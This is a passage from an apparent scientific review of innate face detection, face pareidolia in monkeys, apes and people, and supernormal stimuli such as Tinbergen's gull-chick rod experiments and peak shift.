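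### Chicks that have never seen a face

Chicks can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so researchers can test them after a few days without faces instead of many months. Kobylkov and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which newly hatched chicks preferred a face-like triangle of dots to an inverted one. The chicks also preferred it to an equally top-heavy line of dots, so top-heaviness alone can't account for their choice. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* notes that chicks, like human newborns, lose their preference for face-like patterns when the features are light and the background is dark.

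To look for neurons that might underlie this preference, Kobylkov and colleagues hatched six chicks in the dark, housed them separately in cages without reflective surfaces, and wore black masks around them. Between the 8th and 12th days after hatching, they recorded from 540 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a higher processing area of the bird forebrain. Each chick watched a screen on which dots appeared for half a second inside the outline of a head. The dots formed an upright face-like triangle, an inverted triangle or a line, or showed only some of the facial features, such as the two eyes or the beak.

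A neuron counted as face-selective if its response to the upright triangle differed from its response to every other pattern for at least a tenth of a second. Forty-three neurons (8%) met this criterion, compared with about 20 when the researchers randomly shuffled the trials. In 32 of the 43, the response to the upright triangle differed from the average response to the other patterns by at least a factor of two.

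The excess over chance is statistically solid, but there was also one for the beak alone, with 39 neurons selective by the same test. The inverted triangle and the line had 33 each, barely more than chance. Kobylkov and colleagues also trained a computer program to identify which of 11 patterns a chick was seeing from the activity of its neurons. Using the face-selective neurons, the program correctly identified 42% of the upright triangles, where guessing would give 9%. That figure is partly inflated, because the researchers had chosen those neurons for responding differently to that pattern. Using all the recorded neurons avoids this problem, and the program then identified 24%.

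General visual sensitivity probably doesn't explain the face-selective cells, because the upright and inverted triangles are virtually identical in brightness and fineness of detail, and the cells also distinguished the triangle from the top-heavy line. But the recordings don't show that these cells cause a chick to approach a face. In about a third of the cells, the longest selective response began only after the picture had gone, so they may take part in a later stage of processing. Kobylkov and colleagues also didn't test the cells with photographs of faces or everyday objects, which leaves open how often an ordinary object would cause a false alarm.

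Findings in chicks may not apply to human babies. A chick that can already walk has to stay close to a hen, whereas adults carry a baby and bring their faces to it. Natural selection may therefore have favoured an inborn detector more strongly in chicks than in primates.

### The route through the superior colliculus

If CONSPEC lies below the cortex, as Morton and Johnson proposed, the leading candidate for its location is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that directs gaze. The colliculus receives some signals straight from the retina. Most visual signals pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the visual cortex.

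*Fast Detector/First Responder* (2017) bases its argument on newborns, who turn towards face-like patterns while their cortex is still immature and structures below it very likely control where they look. Work on chicks gives some indirect support. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* reports that damage to several forebrain regions impairs chicks' visual learning, but no such damage had yet affected their tendency to turn towards their own kind.

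Recordings from monkeys show that the colliculus responds to face-like patterns. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 605 neurons there, 216 of which responded to the pictures shown. Three dark blobs on a bright oval produced faster responses than photographs or line drawings of faces. This doesn't make the blobs a supernormal stimulus, because a faster response isn't necessarily a stronger one. Blurring the pictures made no difference, as one would expect of a coarse detector. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the colliculus contains a template for the layout of a face.

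These neurons also respond to objects other than faces. Bogadhi and Hafed (2023), in *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons*, showed monkeys objects from seven categories, along with control images that matched the objects in brightness and spatial detail. Every type of colliculus neuron they identified responded preferentially to the objects. A rapid response to a face may therefore come partly from a system that detects objects of any kind.

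Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, found that neurons in the superior colliculus showed a preference for faces over other objects. The preference appeared within 50 milliseconds of a picture's onset, well before the face patches respond, and the neurons' activity distinguished faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy. To test which route the preference depended on, they inactivated the lateral geniculate nucleus while leaving the direct path from the retina to the colliculus intact. Any face signal that used the direct path should have survived, but nearly all visual responses in the colliculus disappeared, including the preference for faces.

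This is strong evidence that, in these monkeys, the face signal reaches the colliculus through the early visual cortex. The colliculus might still detect faces itself, by combining simple information about edges and contrast from the early visual cortex. The face patches respond too late to be the source of its preference for faces. But the finding undermines the main reason for placing CONSPEC there, which was that the colliculus could detect faces without help from an immature cortex. The direct path might do more in newborns than in older animals, but nobody has shown this in a newborn primate.

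Researchers have used colour to separate the two routes in human infants. The retina's S cones, which respond to short wavelengths such as violet, send no signals directly to the colliculus (*Rapid and coarse face detection*, 2020), so signals from a pattern that only these cones detect must go through the cortex. Nakano and Nakatani (2014) tested two-month-olds, an age when the preference for faces has usually faded. The infants showed no preference for upright faces in ordinary patterns of light and dark, which use both routes, but they did prefer upright faces in patterns visible only to the S cones. Nakano and Nakatani concluded that the cortex already favours faces at two months and that a conflict with the route below the cortex hides this.

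The result is good evidence for an early contribution from the cortex but only indirect evidence for a face detector in the colliculus. The two kinds of pattern might also differ in how clearly a baby sees them. And if the infant colliculus gets visual signals from the cortex, as it does in Yu's monkeys, signals from S-cone patterns avoid only the direct path and could still reach the colliculus through the cortex.

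*Rapid and coarse face detection* reports another test of the direct path, this time in adults. The half of each retina nearer the nose sends more fibres to the colliculus, so if the direct path helps detect faces, people should detect them better when the image falls on that half. The study found no evidence of this advantage.

### How much is hardwired?

The case for an innate detector is strongest in chicks. They prefer a face-like layout to an equally top-heavy pattern before they have seen any face, and some of their neurons respond differently to the two patterns. The evidence for primates supports the weaker claim that infants are probably born with a crude bias towards faces. The results from Sugita's monkeys and the infants with cataracts suggest this, though neither is secure. Fully developed face patches, however, clearly depend on seeing faces, at least in rhesus monkeys.

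An inborn bias towards faces could also arise without a mechanism that evolved to find them. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a model, tested on a robot, that combines the images from two eyes in a simple way. The model favoured faces much as newborns do, without any stored information about what a face looks like. It also predicted newborns' preference for horizontal over vertical stripes, which is unrelated to faces.

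Selectivity for faces can even arise from learning about other things. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived of Face Experience*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture containing a face from the training images of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The network still developed face-selective modules, though less specific to faces than usual, and it had no significant difficulty categorising faces or telling them apart. A monkey that has spent a year looking at hands, toys and furniture might acquire some sensitivity to faces in the same way. This explanation is less plausible for the chicks, which had spent about a week in bare surroundings.

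The monkeys in the superior colliculus recordings had all grown up seeing faces, so their neurons could have learned to prefer them. Kobylkov and colleagues observe that direct evidence of an innate preference would have to come from structures below the cortex in young animals that have never seen a face. No one has yet made such recordings in the superior colliculus, so a hardwired face template in the primate midbrain remains a hypothesis.

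## Do monkeys, apes and adults respond to faces in objects? Looking, choice and search tests

The patterns shown to newborns and chicks in the tests so far contained little besides a face-like layout. A photograph of a pepper with a frightened expression is a harder case, because a face detector has to respond to the layout despite the pepper's colour, texture and outline. Human adults see such faces easily. In *Face pareidolia in the rhesus monkey* (2017), Taubert, Wardle and colleagues asked whether rhesus monkeys see them too. If only humans did, the illusion might depend on a human talent for abstraction, or on years of seeing cartoons in which objects have faces.

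### Rhesus monkeys look longer at illusory faces

According to Discover Magazine's *Even Monkeys See Faces in Things*, five monkeys saw 45 photographs: 15 of objects with illusory faces, 15 of matched objects and 15 of rhesus monkeys' faces. A group of people had confirmed that the objects in the first set looked like faces. The researchers showed the photographs in pairs, in every possible combination, and tracked each monkey's gaze to measure how long it looked at each picture.

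The monkeys looked longer at the illusory faces than at the matched objects. Within an illusory face they concentrated on the "eyes" and "mouth", much as they do with photographs of real faces. Their eye movements were consistent enough for a computer program to predict from them whether a monkey was looking at an illusory face or its matched object. Taubert and colleagues concluded that monkeys experience the illusion too, and that monkeys and humans share a broadly tuned face detector, one that accepts a wide range of patterns.

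More surprisingly, the monkeys looked longer at the illusory faces than at the faces of real monkeys. If looking time measured how strongly a face detector responds, a pepper with two holes and a slit would be a supernormal stimulus. It could be one, since some objects have "eyes" that are larger or darker than any monkey's. But the photographs varied in many ways at once, so they can't show which exaggeration, if any, held the monkeys' gaze. Testing that would require a series in which one feature grew step by step.

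The monkeys may have needed longer to make sense of an odd picture. A monkey's face is familiar and may take only a glance to recognize, whereas a pepper with a face fits two categories. Total looking time doesn't separate the initial attraction from the inspection that follows. Each photograph belonged to 44 of the 990 possible pairs, so it should have seemed less odd with repetition. Comparing early pairs with late ones would help show whether the preference faded too.

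The result also depends on which image was shown beside the illusory face. *Seeing two faces together*, an eye-tracking study of humans and rhesus monkeys, found that viewing time varied with the kinds of face shown side by side. A direct stare can be a threat among rhesus monkeys, so they might look longer at an illusory face partly to avoid looking at the monkey pictured next to it.

Chimpanzees behaved differently in a related test. Gonçalves, Hattori and Adachi (2022), in *Staring death in the face*, showed seven chimpanzees a chimpanzee's face, a chimpanzee's skull and a skull-shaped stone together on a screen for six seconds. The chimpanzees looked longest at the real face, although none had previous experience of skulls. A novel object that roughly resembles a face therefore does not always hold attention longer than a real face. The comparison with the monkeys is loose, since the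 species differ and a skull is the remains of a face rather than an object that happens to look like one.

### Faces or small round shapes?

The monkeys may not have seen faces at all. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, a study of neurons in monkeys, notes that monkeys also tend to look at small round parts of objects with no real or illusory face. Such parts are more common in illusory faces than in matched objects. A matched pepper has the same colour and texture as the pepper with a face, but it may lack the two holes.

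A preference for small round shapes could explain most of the findings from 2017. Monkeys with this preference would look longer at the illusory faces, and their gaze would land on the "eyes" and perhaps the "mouth". The computer program's success is also consistent with this explanation, because gaze would follow a different path over an object with conspicuous holes than over one without them. The skull experiments are similarly ambiguous. Chimpanzees looked longer at chimpanzee skulls than at those of cats, dogs or rats, and Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the skulls keep enough face-like features to trigger a face detector. But within a skull the chimpanzees looked longest at the teeth, so one familiar part might have drawn them rather than the whole layout.

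A good test would rearrange the parts of each object. If monkeys looked just as long at a pepper whose holes and slit had been moved out of their face-like positions as at the original, the small round shapes would be enough to explain the preference.

Some indirect evidence comes from monkeys with damage to the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that helps to detect threats and other things that matter to an animal. *The cortical and subcortical correlates of face pareidolia in the macaque brain* reports that the amygdala of intact monkeys responds more to illusory faces than to matched objects. In *Amygdala lesions eliminate viewing preferences for faces in rhesus monkeys*, Taubert, Flessert and colleagues (2018) tested monkeys that had lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain. When a face and an object appeared together, these monkeys showed no preference for the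 face, whether it was a real monkey's or an illusory one. They looked instead at features with high low-level salience, meaning those that stand out through simple properties such as contrast.

The monkeys with amygdala lesions lost their preference for illusory faces along with their preference for real ones, which suggests that the two preferences have a common source. If illusory faces attracted monkeys only because holes and slits are conspicuous, that preference should have survived, since the monkeys with lesions were drawn to conspicuous features. The common source could be an attraction to eyes rather than to faces. Dal Monte, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *Amygdala lesions in rhesus macaques decrease attention to threat*, found that monkeys with such lesions spend less time exploring the eyes in pictures of faces. If the amygdala directs gaze to anything that looks like an eye,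 losing it would remove the preference for a pepper with two holes even in a monkey that had never seen the pepper as a face.

The finding may not extend to humans. *Preferential attention to animals and people is independent of the amygdala* describes four patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. In a test of how quickly they noticed a change in a scene, they still gave priority to people and animals. Noticing changes is a different task from looking freely at two pictures, so this result doesn't contradict the monkey finding, but it is a reason not to assume that every kind of attention to faces needs the amygdala.

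### Monkeys don't choose illusory faces, but children do

Flessert, Taubert and Beran (2023), in *Assessing the perception of face pareidolia in children (Homo sapiens), rhesus monkeys*, used a choice test instead of measuring free looking. They trained rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and preschool children to choose pictures of faces over other pictures on a computer, then offered them illusory faces alongside pictures without faces. All three species kept choosing real faces when these were available, but only the children chose illusory faces more often than chance.

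One of the researchers, Jessica Taubert, had also led the 2017 experiment, and the two results appear to conflict. A strict criterion for what counts as a face doesn't explain the monkeys' failure, because a monkey that has to choose a picture needs only to find the illusory face slightly more face-like than the alternative. Either the monkeys' choices depended on something that illusory faces lack, or their sense of a face in the object was too weak or brief to guide a choice.

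The training itself may have caused this. Real faces differ from most objects in skin, fur, colour, outline and more, so a monkey can earn every reward by learning just one of these differences. Illusory faces lack all of these features. Flessert and colleagues similarly suggest that monkeys may rely more on individual features than on their overall arrangement. They also suggest that human experience makes children readier to treat objects as if they were alive, which returns to an idea that the 2017 study had seemed to rule out. Illusory faces might attract attention without any exposure to cartoons, but cartoons could teach children that a thing with two dots and a line belongs with faces.

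Training monkeys on faces that vary widely in colour, texture and outline would help to separate these explanations. If the rewarded pictures shared only their layout, and the monkeys still failed to choose illusory faces, the case against monkeys seeing the illusion would be much stronger.

### Chimpanzees find illusory faces but don't match them to real ones

Chimpanzees show a similar split within a single species. *I've just seen a face* (Tomonaga, 2025) describes an earlier study in which chimpanzees found photographs of face-like objects among other objects. They did worse when the researchers shifted parts of the picture sideways so that the face no longer lined up, but not when the researchers did the same to photographs of fruit. This is evidence that chimpanzees respond to the arrangement of the parts and not just the parts themselves. The 2017 experiment with monkeys did not provide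 such evidence.

But when the same chimpanzees saw a real face and had to pick the picture that went with it, they did not pick the face-like object. They also failed when they saw the object and had to pick the face. Tomonaga distinguishes two ways a person might see an illusory face. In a bottom-up process, a face-like layout triggers the detector automatically. In a top-down process, the viewer expects a face and looks for one, even where the layout is barely there. Tomonaga suggests that chimpanzees might have the bottom-up process but make little use of the top-down one.

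Tomonaga then tested whether chimpanzees can search for a face that isn't there. Five chimpanzees saw three patches of visual noise at a time, like the static on an old television, and earned a piece of apple by touching the one that contained a faint picture. The pictures were chimpanzee faces in the first stage of the experiment, human faces in the second and Japanese characters in the last. Each stage also had 300 trials, mixed in with the others, in which all three patches were pure noise. On these trials the chimpanzees received apple half the time, whichever patch they touched.

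If a chimpanzee was looking for a face, the patches it chose should have differed from the others in some consistent way. Tomonaga averaged the chosen and rejected patches separately, then subtracted one average from the other. For all three kinds of picture, the two averages differed in some regions by more than expected by chance. No such regions appeared when a computer chose patches at random.

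The chimpanzees' choices were therefore not random, but they do not show that the chimpanzees saw faces. The chosen patches were on average slightly darker in the middle than the rejected ones, and a chimpanzee that picked the darkest patch would also produce significant regions. The darkening was greatest when the targets were characters, so the method detects a search for any practised target. Two of the five chimpanzees had almost no significant regions in the stage with chimpanzee faces, and another had almost none with human faces. Tomonaga concludes only that the chimpanzees may have been trying to find faces or letters, possibly through some form of top-down processing.

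### Human adults find illusory faces faster

In human adults, the illusion might come from rapid detection or from a slower thought that the object resembles a face. Search tests address this by measuring how quickly people find a target. In *A visual search advantage for illusory faces in objects*, Keys, Taubert and Wardle (2021) found that people located illusory faces faster than matched objects.

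In their first experiment, 18 students saw a target picture for 1.6 seconds and then had to decide whether it was present in a display of 16, 32 or 64 pictures. Each display showed only one kind of object. For example, a fried egg with a face appeared among other fried eggs. The comparison target was a fried egg without a face, shown among the same distractors. The students didn't know that any of the objects would look like faces.

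Keys and colleagues also measured how much each extra picture slowed the search. An object that "pops out", like a red dot among green ones, takes about the same time to find however many others surround it. Each extra picture added about 18 milliseconds to the search for an illusory face and 25 to the search for a matched object. The researchers cite a benchmark of about 6 milliseconds for an efficient search, so the illusory faces evidently didn't pop out.

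Their second experiment added real human faces and used smaller displays of mixed objects. Another 18 students took part.

| Pictures in the display | Time saved by an illusory face over a matched object | Time saved by a real face over an illusory face |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 175 ms | 136 ms |
| 8 | 133 ms | 280 ms |
| 16 | 255 ms | 453 ms |

Real faces had a larger advantage in larger displays, because each extra picture slowed the search for them by only 16 milliseconds, compared with 41 for illusory faces and 49 for matched objects. The difference between the last two was not significant. People found real faces faster than illusory ones at every display size, which is the opposite of what the monkeys' looking times might suggest. But Keys and colleagues note that human faces also differ from objects in colour and shape, which would make them easier to find even without a face detector.

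The advantage of the illusory faces can't come from skin colour or the outline of a head. Keys and colleagues take it as evidence for a rapid detector that responds to widely varying face-like features. However, in the first experiment people were also faster to say that an illusory face was absent, when the display contained no illusory face to set off a detector. Part of the benefit may have come from the preview, because an egg with an expression could be easier to remember and to tell apart from other eggs. Keys and colleagues attribute the faster "absent" responses to when people decide to stop searching, and the difference was not significant in their second experiment.

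Collyer, Ireland and Susilo (2024) tested the limits of the effect with displays of 16, 25 or 36 pictures. According to Miti and colleagues, the 2024 study found an advantage for illusory faces when the comparison targets varied from trial to trial, as the illusory faces did, but not when the comparison target was always a flower. When people also had no preview of the target, they were slower to find illusory faces than flowers. Flowers look alike, so people could prepare for them better than for a set of unrelated objects with faces. The comparison may therefore underestimate how much an illusory face helps, but it shows that the help is small enough for an ordinary difference between targets to cancel it.

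Results from two other methods also suggest that the process is rapid. Saurels, Peluso and Taubert (2024), in *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision*, asked people to move their eyes as quickly as possible to either a face or an item of food, and found an advantage for objects with illusory faces in peripheral vision. Caruana and Seymour, in *Objects that induce face pareidolia are prioritized by the visual system*, hid pictures from awareness using Stein and colleagues' method, and found that objects with illusory faces had priority in reaching awareness.

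### Do illusory faces capture attention?

Finding an illusory face quickly when searching for it is different from noticing it while searching for something else. In a 2008 experiment, adults took longer to decide whether a display contained a butterfly when one of the other pictures was a human face. Miti and colleagues tried to reproduce this with real and illusory faces, but neither slowed the search.

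Their first experiment, run online, had 36 participants and 360 trials. When a butterfly was present, the average response took 683 milliseconds with a real face in the display, 675 with an illusory face and 687 with only ordinary objects. A second version in the laboratory also gave no evidence that either kind of face captured attention. Because real faces failed to capture attention too, the experiment can't show that a face-like layout attracts less attention than a real face. A Bayesian analysis of the first experiment gave only weak evidence that the kind of distractor made no difference to speed.

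Afterwards, 32 of the 36 participants reported having seen human faces in the displays, but only 14 reported any face-like objects, even though each of the eight illusory faces had appeared about 15 times. Miti and colleagues had chosen these eight for their strong resemblance to happy faces. The rest of the participants either never saw the illusory faces, because their attention was on butterflies, or saw them briefly and forgot.

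### Illusory faces seem familiar

As the first section described, Kreichman and colleagues found no consistent improvement in memory for illusory faces, but people were more willing to say that they had seen one before. The researchers had expected better memory because such objects are surprising. Paying attention to an illusory face might also be expected to help people remember it.

A further experiment reduced the influence of this readiness by showing two pictures at once and asking which was old. When both were new, people tended to pick the illusory face over a picture of another kind. This preference can't depend on memory of the pictures themselves, since people hadn't seen either before. They might have formed a false memory of the illusory face, but their confidence ratings suggested a vaguer sense of familiarity. The experiments had 281 participants altogether, far more than the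 search studies.

In one experiment, people were more willing to answer "seen it" for strong illusory faces than for photographs of real human faces. The monkeys similarly looked longer at illusory faces than at real ones, but neither result is evidence of a supernormal response. In one of the two sets of pictures, people were also more willing to answer "seen it" for matched objects than for real faces, so something other than the appearance of a face must partly explain their answers.

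### Emotion and sex in faces that have neither

People readily describe the mood of an illusory face. In *A shared mechanism for facial expression in human faces and face pareidolia*, Alais, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that ratings of expression were reliable, both when one person repeated them and between people. Each rating was also influenced by the previous picture. An illusory face looked happier after a happy one and angrier after an angry one, as happens when people rate a series of human faces. The researchers infer that people use a common mechanism to judge expression in both.

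*Illusory faces are more likely to be perceived as male than female* (2022) extended the ratings to age and sex. ScienceAlert reports that volunteers saw most of the faces as young, and rated 34% of the pictures as happy, 19% as surprised, 19% as neutral and 14% as angry. They could call a face male, female or neutral, and the average rating leaned towards male for 90% of the pictures and towards female for 9%. The researchers argue in their summary that features that are enough for people to detect a face are not generally enough for them to see it as female.

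Wardle, Ewing and colleagues, in *Children perceive illusory faces in objects as male more often than female*, tested 412 people aged 4 to 80 and found this bias in children as well as adults. *Gender perception of pareidolia faces in emergency department patients*, in which over 80% of attributions were male, explains the bias as a default: people call a face male when it lacks signs they associate with women, such as long hair or eyelashes. The bias therefore probably doesn't come from the face detector.

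Perceived sex also affects how quickly people read an expression. PsyPost's *We apply human biases to illusory faces in inanimate objects* reports that people recognised happy expressions faster than angry ones only in illusory faces that looked feminine, and were quicker to recognise anger in those that looked masculine. Similar effects occur with real faces. Together with the ratings, this is good evidence that people apply the same social judgements to illusory faces as they do to each other.

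Such answers still depend on what people are asked. A person asked to rate the mood of an electrical socket will look for a face in it. Stuart (2025), in *One Object With Two Identities*, notes that researchers comparing illusory and human faces have often told participants to look for facial structure. Such instructions can have a considerable effect. In an experiment that Tomonaga describes, people detected the same briefly flashed top-heavy pattern more often when they were looking for faces than for triangles.

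### Why looking, choosing and reporting can disagree

A looking test doesn't require an animal to decide what a picture is, so even a partial resemblance to a face can make the animal look longer. A choice test measures whether a picture fits the rule the animal learned in training. A search test measures how fast someone can find a picture, usually one they have just seen. What people report depends on what they are willing to call a face once an experimenter has mentioned faces.

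The rhesus monkeys' long looks and chance-level choices are therefore compatible, and could be explained in two ways. The monkeys may have a detector that turns their gaze towards illusory faces without affecting how they sort pictures into categories. Or they may never see a face in the object and look only at its parts. The lesion study supports a link between this looking and real faces, but it doesn't show whether the link is the whole face or the eyes.

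A test without training might do better, such as Kato and Mugitani's, in which infants heard a tone. If monkeys expect calls to come from a mouth, and they shift their gaze towards the "mouth" of a pepper when they hear a call, that would show that they treat that part as a mouth. A preference for round shapes wouldn't predict that shift.

Finding out whether an illusory face is rewarding requires a different kind of test. Deaner (2005), in *Monkeys pay per view*, let rhesus monkeys choose between two targets that delivered different amounts of juice, one of which also showed them a picture. The study measured the picture's value as the amount of juice a monkey gave up when it chose the two targets equally often. Long looks may not mean that a picture is rewarding, since a monkey might stare at a strange pepper for several seconds but not give up any juice to see it again.

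## Experiments with exaggerated models in animals, and why exaggeration works

To test whether an exaggerated feature draws a stronger response than a real one, experimenters need stimuli that differ only in that feature. Photographs of face-like peppers and sockets vary in too many other ways. By the 1940s, ethologists, who study instinctive behaviour in animals, had avoided this problem by building simplified models of animals, called dummies, and altering one part at a time.

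The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen made the method famous. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argues that an innate response depends on only a few parts of a situation, which he calls sign stimuli. The animal ignores the rest, even if its senses register it. In spring a male stickleback, a small fish with a red belly, attacks crude models with red undersides much more than realistic models without red. A robin defending its territory attacks a tuft of red feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. These false alarms aren't evidence of a supernormal response, because the dummies weren't tested against a real rival in full colour.

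### The gull chicks and the red rod

A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. Its chicks peck at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen describes a 1937 test by Goethe in which two newly hatched chicks pecked 66 times at a stuffed gull's head with the patch, and 26 times at a head whose patch Goethe had painted yellow. Goethe also saw chicks peck at other red things, such as cherries and rubber soles.

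Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950) showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and compared how much the chicks pecked at them. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, more than at any of the heads. The rod became a textbook example of a supernormal stimulus, although Tinbergen and Perdeck never tested its advantage statistically.

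*Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) reports the missing test in a closely related species with the same red patch. The 31 chicks had hatched in an incubator and were on average 23 hours old. Each saw three models in random order, for 30 seconds each: a flat card model of a gull's head in profile, a card model of the head from below, and a red rod 3 mm thick. The chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, the profile 17.1 times and the underside 16.2 times. They pecked the rod about 27% more than the profile, a highly significant difference.

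In a separate test, Ross-Smith compared the card profile with the head of a real, dead gull and found no significant difference in pecking (17.3 for the card and 17.1 for the real head). Card therefore seems a fair substitute for a real head when the chicks are very young. Heavier chicks, which were probably older, pecked more at the real head and less at the card, so with older chicks, comparing the rod with card could overstate how well the rod does against a real head. None of these tests included a living parent, which moves and calls.

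### Which features matter, and how far

Ross-Smith then tested the rod's four features. In one experiment, 22 chicks saw model heads that each had one of these features added. In another, 22 different chicks saw heads with three of the four. The table gives the average number of pecks in 30 seconds.

| Feature of the rod | Head with only this feature | Head with the other three features |
|---|---|---|
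| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| *Plain head, for comparison* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Complete rod, for comparison* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The white stripes had the largest effect in both experiments, probably followed by the red colour. Length and thinness had little effect. This fits an older result from another species. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman found that a head with an extremely long, thin bill was not clearly more effective than an ordinary one.

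In the first experiment, the gains from the four separate features add up to about 11 pecks, which is close to the 10.5 more pecks that the complete rod drew than the plain head. The chicks responded as if they were adding up separate pieces of evidence. A detector that adds up features doesn't require them to fit together, which would explain how a rod with no eyes and no head can draw so many pecks.

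In the second experiment, the rod did not draw significantly more pecks than the plain head, mainly because the chicks pecked the plain head about twice as often as in the first experiment. Ross-Smith suggests that the other models, most of which had at least three of the rod's features, had raised the chicks' general level of pecking. The chicks may also have been pecking almost as fast as they could. The effect therefore has no fixed size. Depending on the other models in the test, the rod drew twice as many pecks as the head, about a quarter more, or hardly any more.

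Exaggeration also had limits. Ross-Smith gave 54 chicks rods of seven thicknesses, with the stripes scaled to match. Pecking rose from 13.3 for a rod 1 mm thick to 18.6 at 3 mm and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. Stripes 2 or 3 mm wide generally drew more pecks than narrower ones, but covering the whole rod with stripes did not consistently draw more than using three. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that larger patches on a head draw more pecks within the natural range, but Ross-Smith found nearly identical responses to medium and large patches.

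### What does the rod exaggerate?

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod exaggerated a real view of the parent. A chick crouching in the nest would first see the bill from below, where it looks narrow and the patch looks like a thin red streak. Ross-Smith tested this idea with a card model of the underside, and the chicks pecked it no more than the profile. The idea also doesn't explain the white stripes, since no gull in this group has them. Tinbergen and Perdeck said only that the stripes added contrast.

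Ross-Smith leans towards the explanation that the rod looks like food. Parents on the island where the experiments took place feed their young chicks reddish, segmented ragworms, and a few pale stripes on a thin red rod might resemble the segments. Conover and Miller (1981) noticed that gull chicks gave peeping calls to model heads but were fairly quiet with rods, even while pecking them vigorously. They concluded that the chicks took the rods for food.

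If so, the rod draws more pecks because it triggers feeding, not because it is an exaggerated parent. Chicks peck both to beg and to feed. Ross-Smith could not rule out a third possibility, that the preference is an accidental by-product of the chick's nervous system. The experiments therefore show that an artificial object can draw more pecks than a model of the parent's head, but not that exaggerating the parent's features is the reason.

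### The corrected data on colour

Another of Tinbergen's gull experiments has attracted more criticism. In 1947 he showed wild chicks model heads with patches of different colours. Talpa's *The red spot* reproduces a 2009 *Nature* news story in which John Whitfield follows the data through Tinbergen's later publications. The chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. In 1949 Tinbergen blamed the design, saying the chicks might have grown tired of the red patch because he had presented it much more often than the others. When he compared red and black again, presenting them equally often, the chicks preferred red. He used that result to correct the original figures. His books of 1951 and 1953 gave the corrected result without mentioning the correction.

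Tinbergen's data sheets stayed at Leiden University when he moved to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate noticed the discrepancies and began discussing them in lectures, and that some students then proposed repeating the experiment. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) describes the repeat, which used replicas of the original models. The researchers first showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had. Red was not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it declined disproportionately. When the researchers showed every patch equally often, red came first and the other models kept the same order.

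Tinbergen's guess was right, but he had presented an estimate as an observation. The dispute is about the colour of the patch, so it doesn't weaken the result with the rod. It does show that how often an animal sees a model can change which model it prefers. This is a problem for any test of exaggeration, because an exaggerated model is usually also new to the animal, which may prefer it simply because it has tired of the ordinary one. Ross-Smith's main comparison largely avoids this problem, since each chick saw each type of model once.

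### Peak shift

Psychologists found a similar bias in responses that animals had learned. A pigeon might get food for pecking at a light of one colour but not for pecking at a slightly different colour. When it later sees a range of colours, it may peck most at one it never saw in training, beyond the rewarded colour on the side away from the unrewarded one. This effect is called *peak shift*, and the classic demonstration is Hanson (1959).

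Learning about the two colours can produce the shift without any special preference for extremes. Reward makes the rewarded colour and similar colours attractive, while lack of reward makes the other colour and those similar to it unattractive. Where these effects overlap, the second partly cancels the first. The overlap is greater on the side nearer the unrewarded colour, so the strongest response shifts to the other side of the rewarded colour. The shift is small because training adds little attraction to colours very different from the rewarded one. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe the preference as "directional, but limited".

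In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed how animals from insects to humans respond to stimuli that differ from familiar ones. They found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal responses, and attributed both to interference between stimuli that call for a response and stimuli that don't.

When a change to a familiar stimulus rearranges the stimulation of the sense organs but keeps the total amount constant, the animal's response follows a bell curve that peaks close to the familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the response to that stimulus. When a change increases the intensity of the stimulation, the response often keeps rising, and some novel stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than familiar ones. Ghirlanda and Enquist's earlier model represents each stimulus by the pattern of activity it produces in the animal's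 receptors. A brighter light produces more activity, whereas moving a spot mostly shifts the same activity to other receptors.

This suggests that enlarging or darkening a face's eyes leaves more room for a supernormal response than moving them up or down. But the distinction isn't reliable in every case. A thicker rod stimulates more of a chick's retina, yet the chicks pecked less at the thickest rods.

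### Why natural selection may not correct the error

Peak shift in the strict sense requires training, and Ross-Smith's incubator chicks had not been trained. In *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, Staddon (1975) proposes an evolutionary counterpart to peak shift. If animals never encounter extreme stimuli, natural selection may not curb their responses to them.

Two gull chicks could respond identically to every bill in their colony, yet respond differently to a bill redder than any gull's, with one pecking faster than usual and the other more slowly. Because no gull has such a bill, both chicks get the same amount of food, and natural selection can't favour either. Each chick's response to the redder bill would depend on how its nervous system happens to work.

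This explains how an odd response could survive, but not why it should favour exaggeration. That preference has to come from selection against mistakes that do harm the chick. If everything a chick should ignore is less red than a bill, selection favours chicks that respond more strongly to redder things. A response that keeps rising beyond the reddest real bill does no harm, because the chick meets nothing that red in the nest. If some common object were redder than any bill, the response would have to fall again at that level of redness. Ross-Smith cites simple neural network models by Arak and Enquist in which such hidden preferences arise without serving any purpose.

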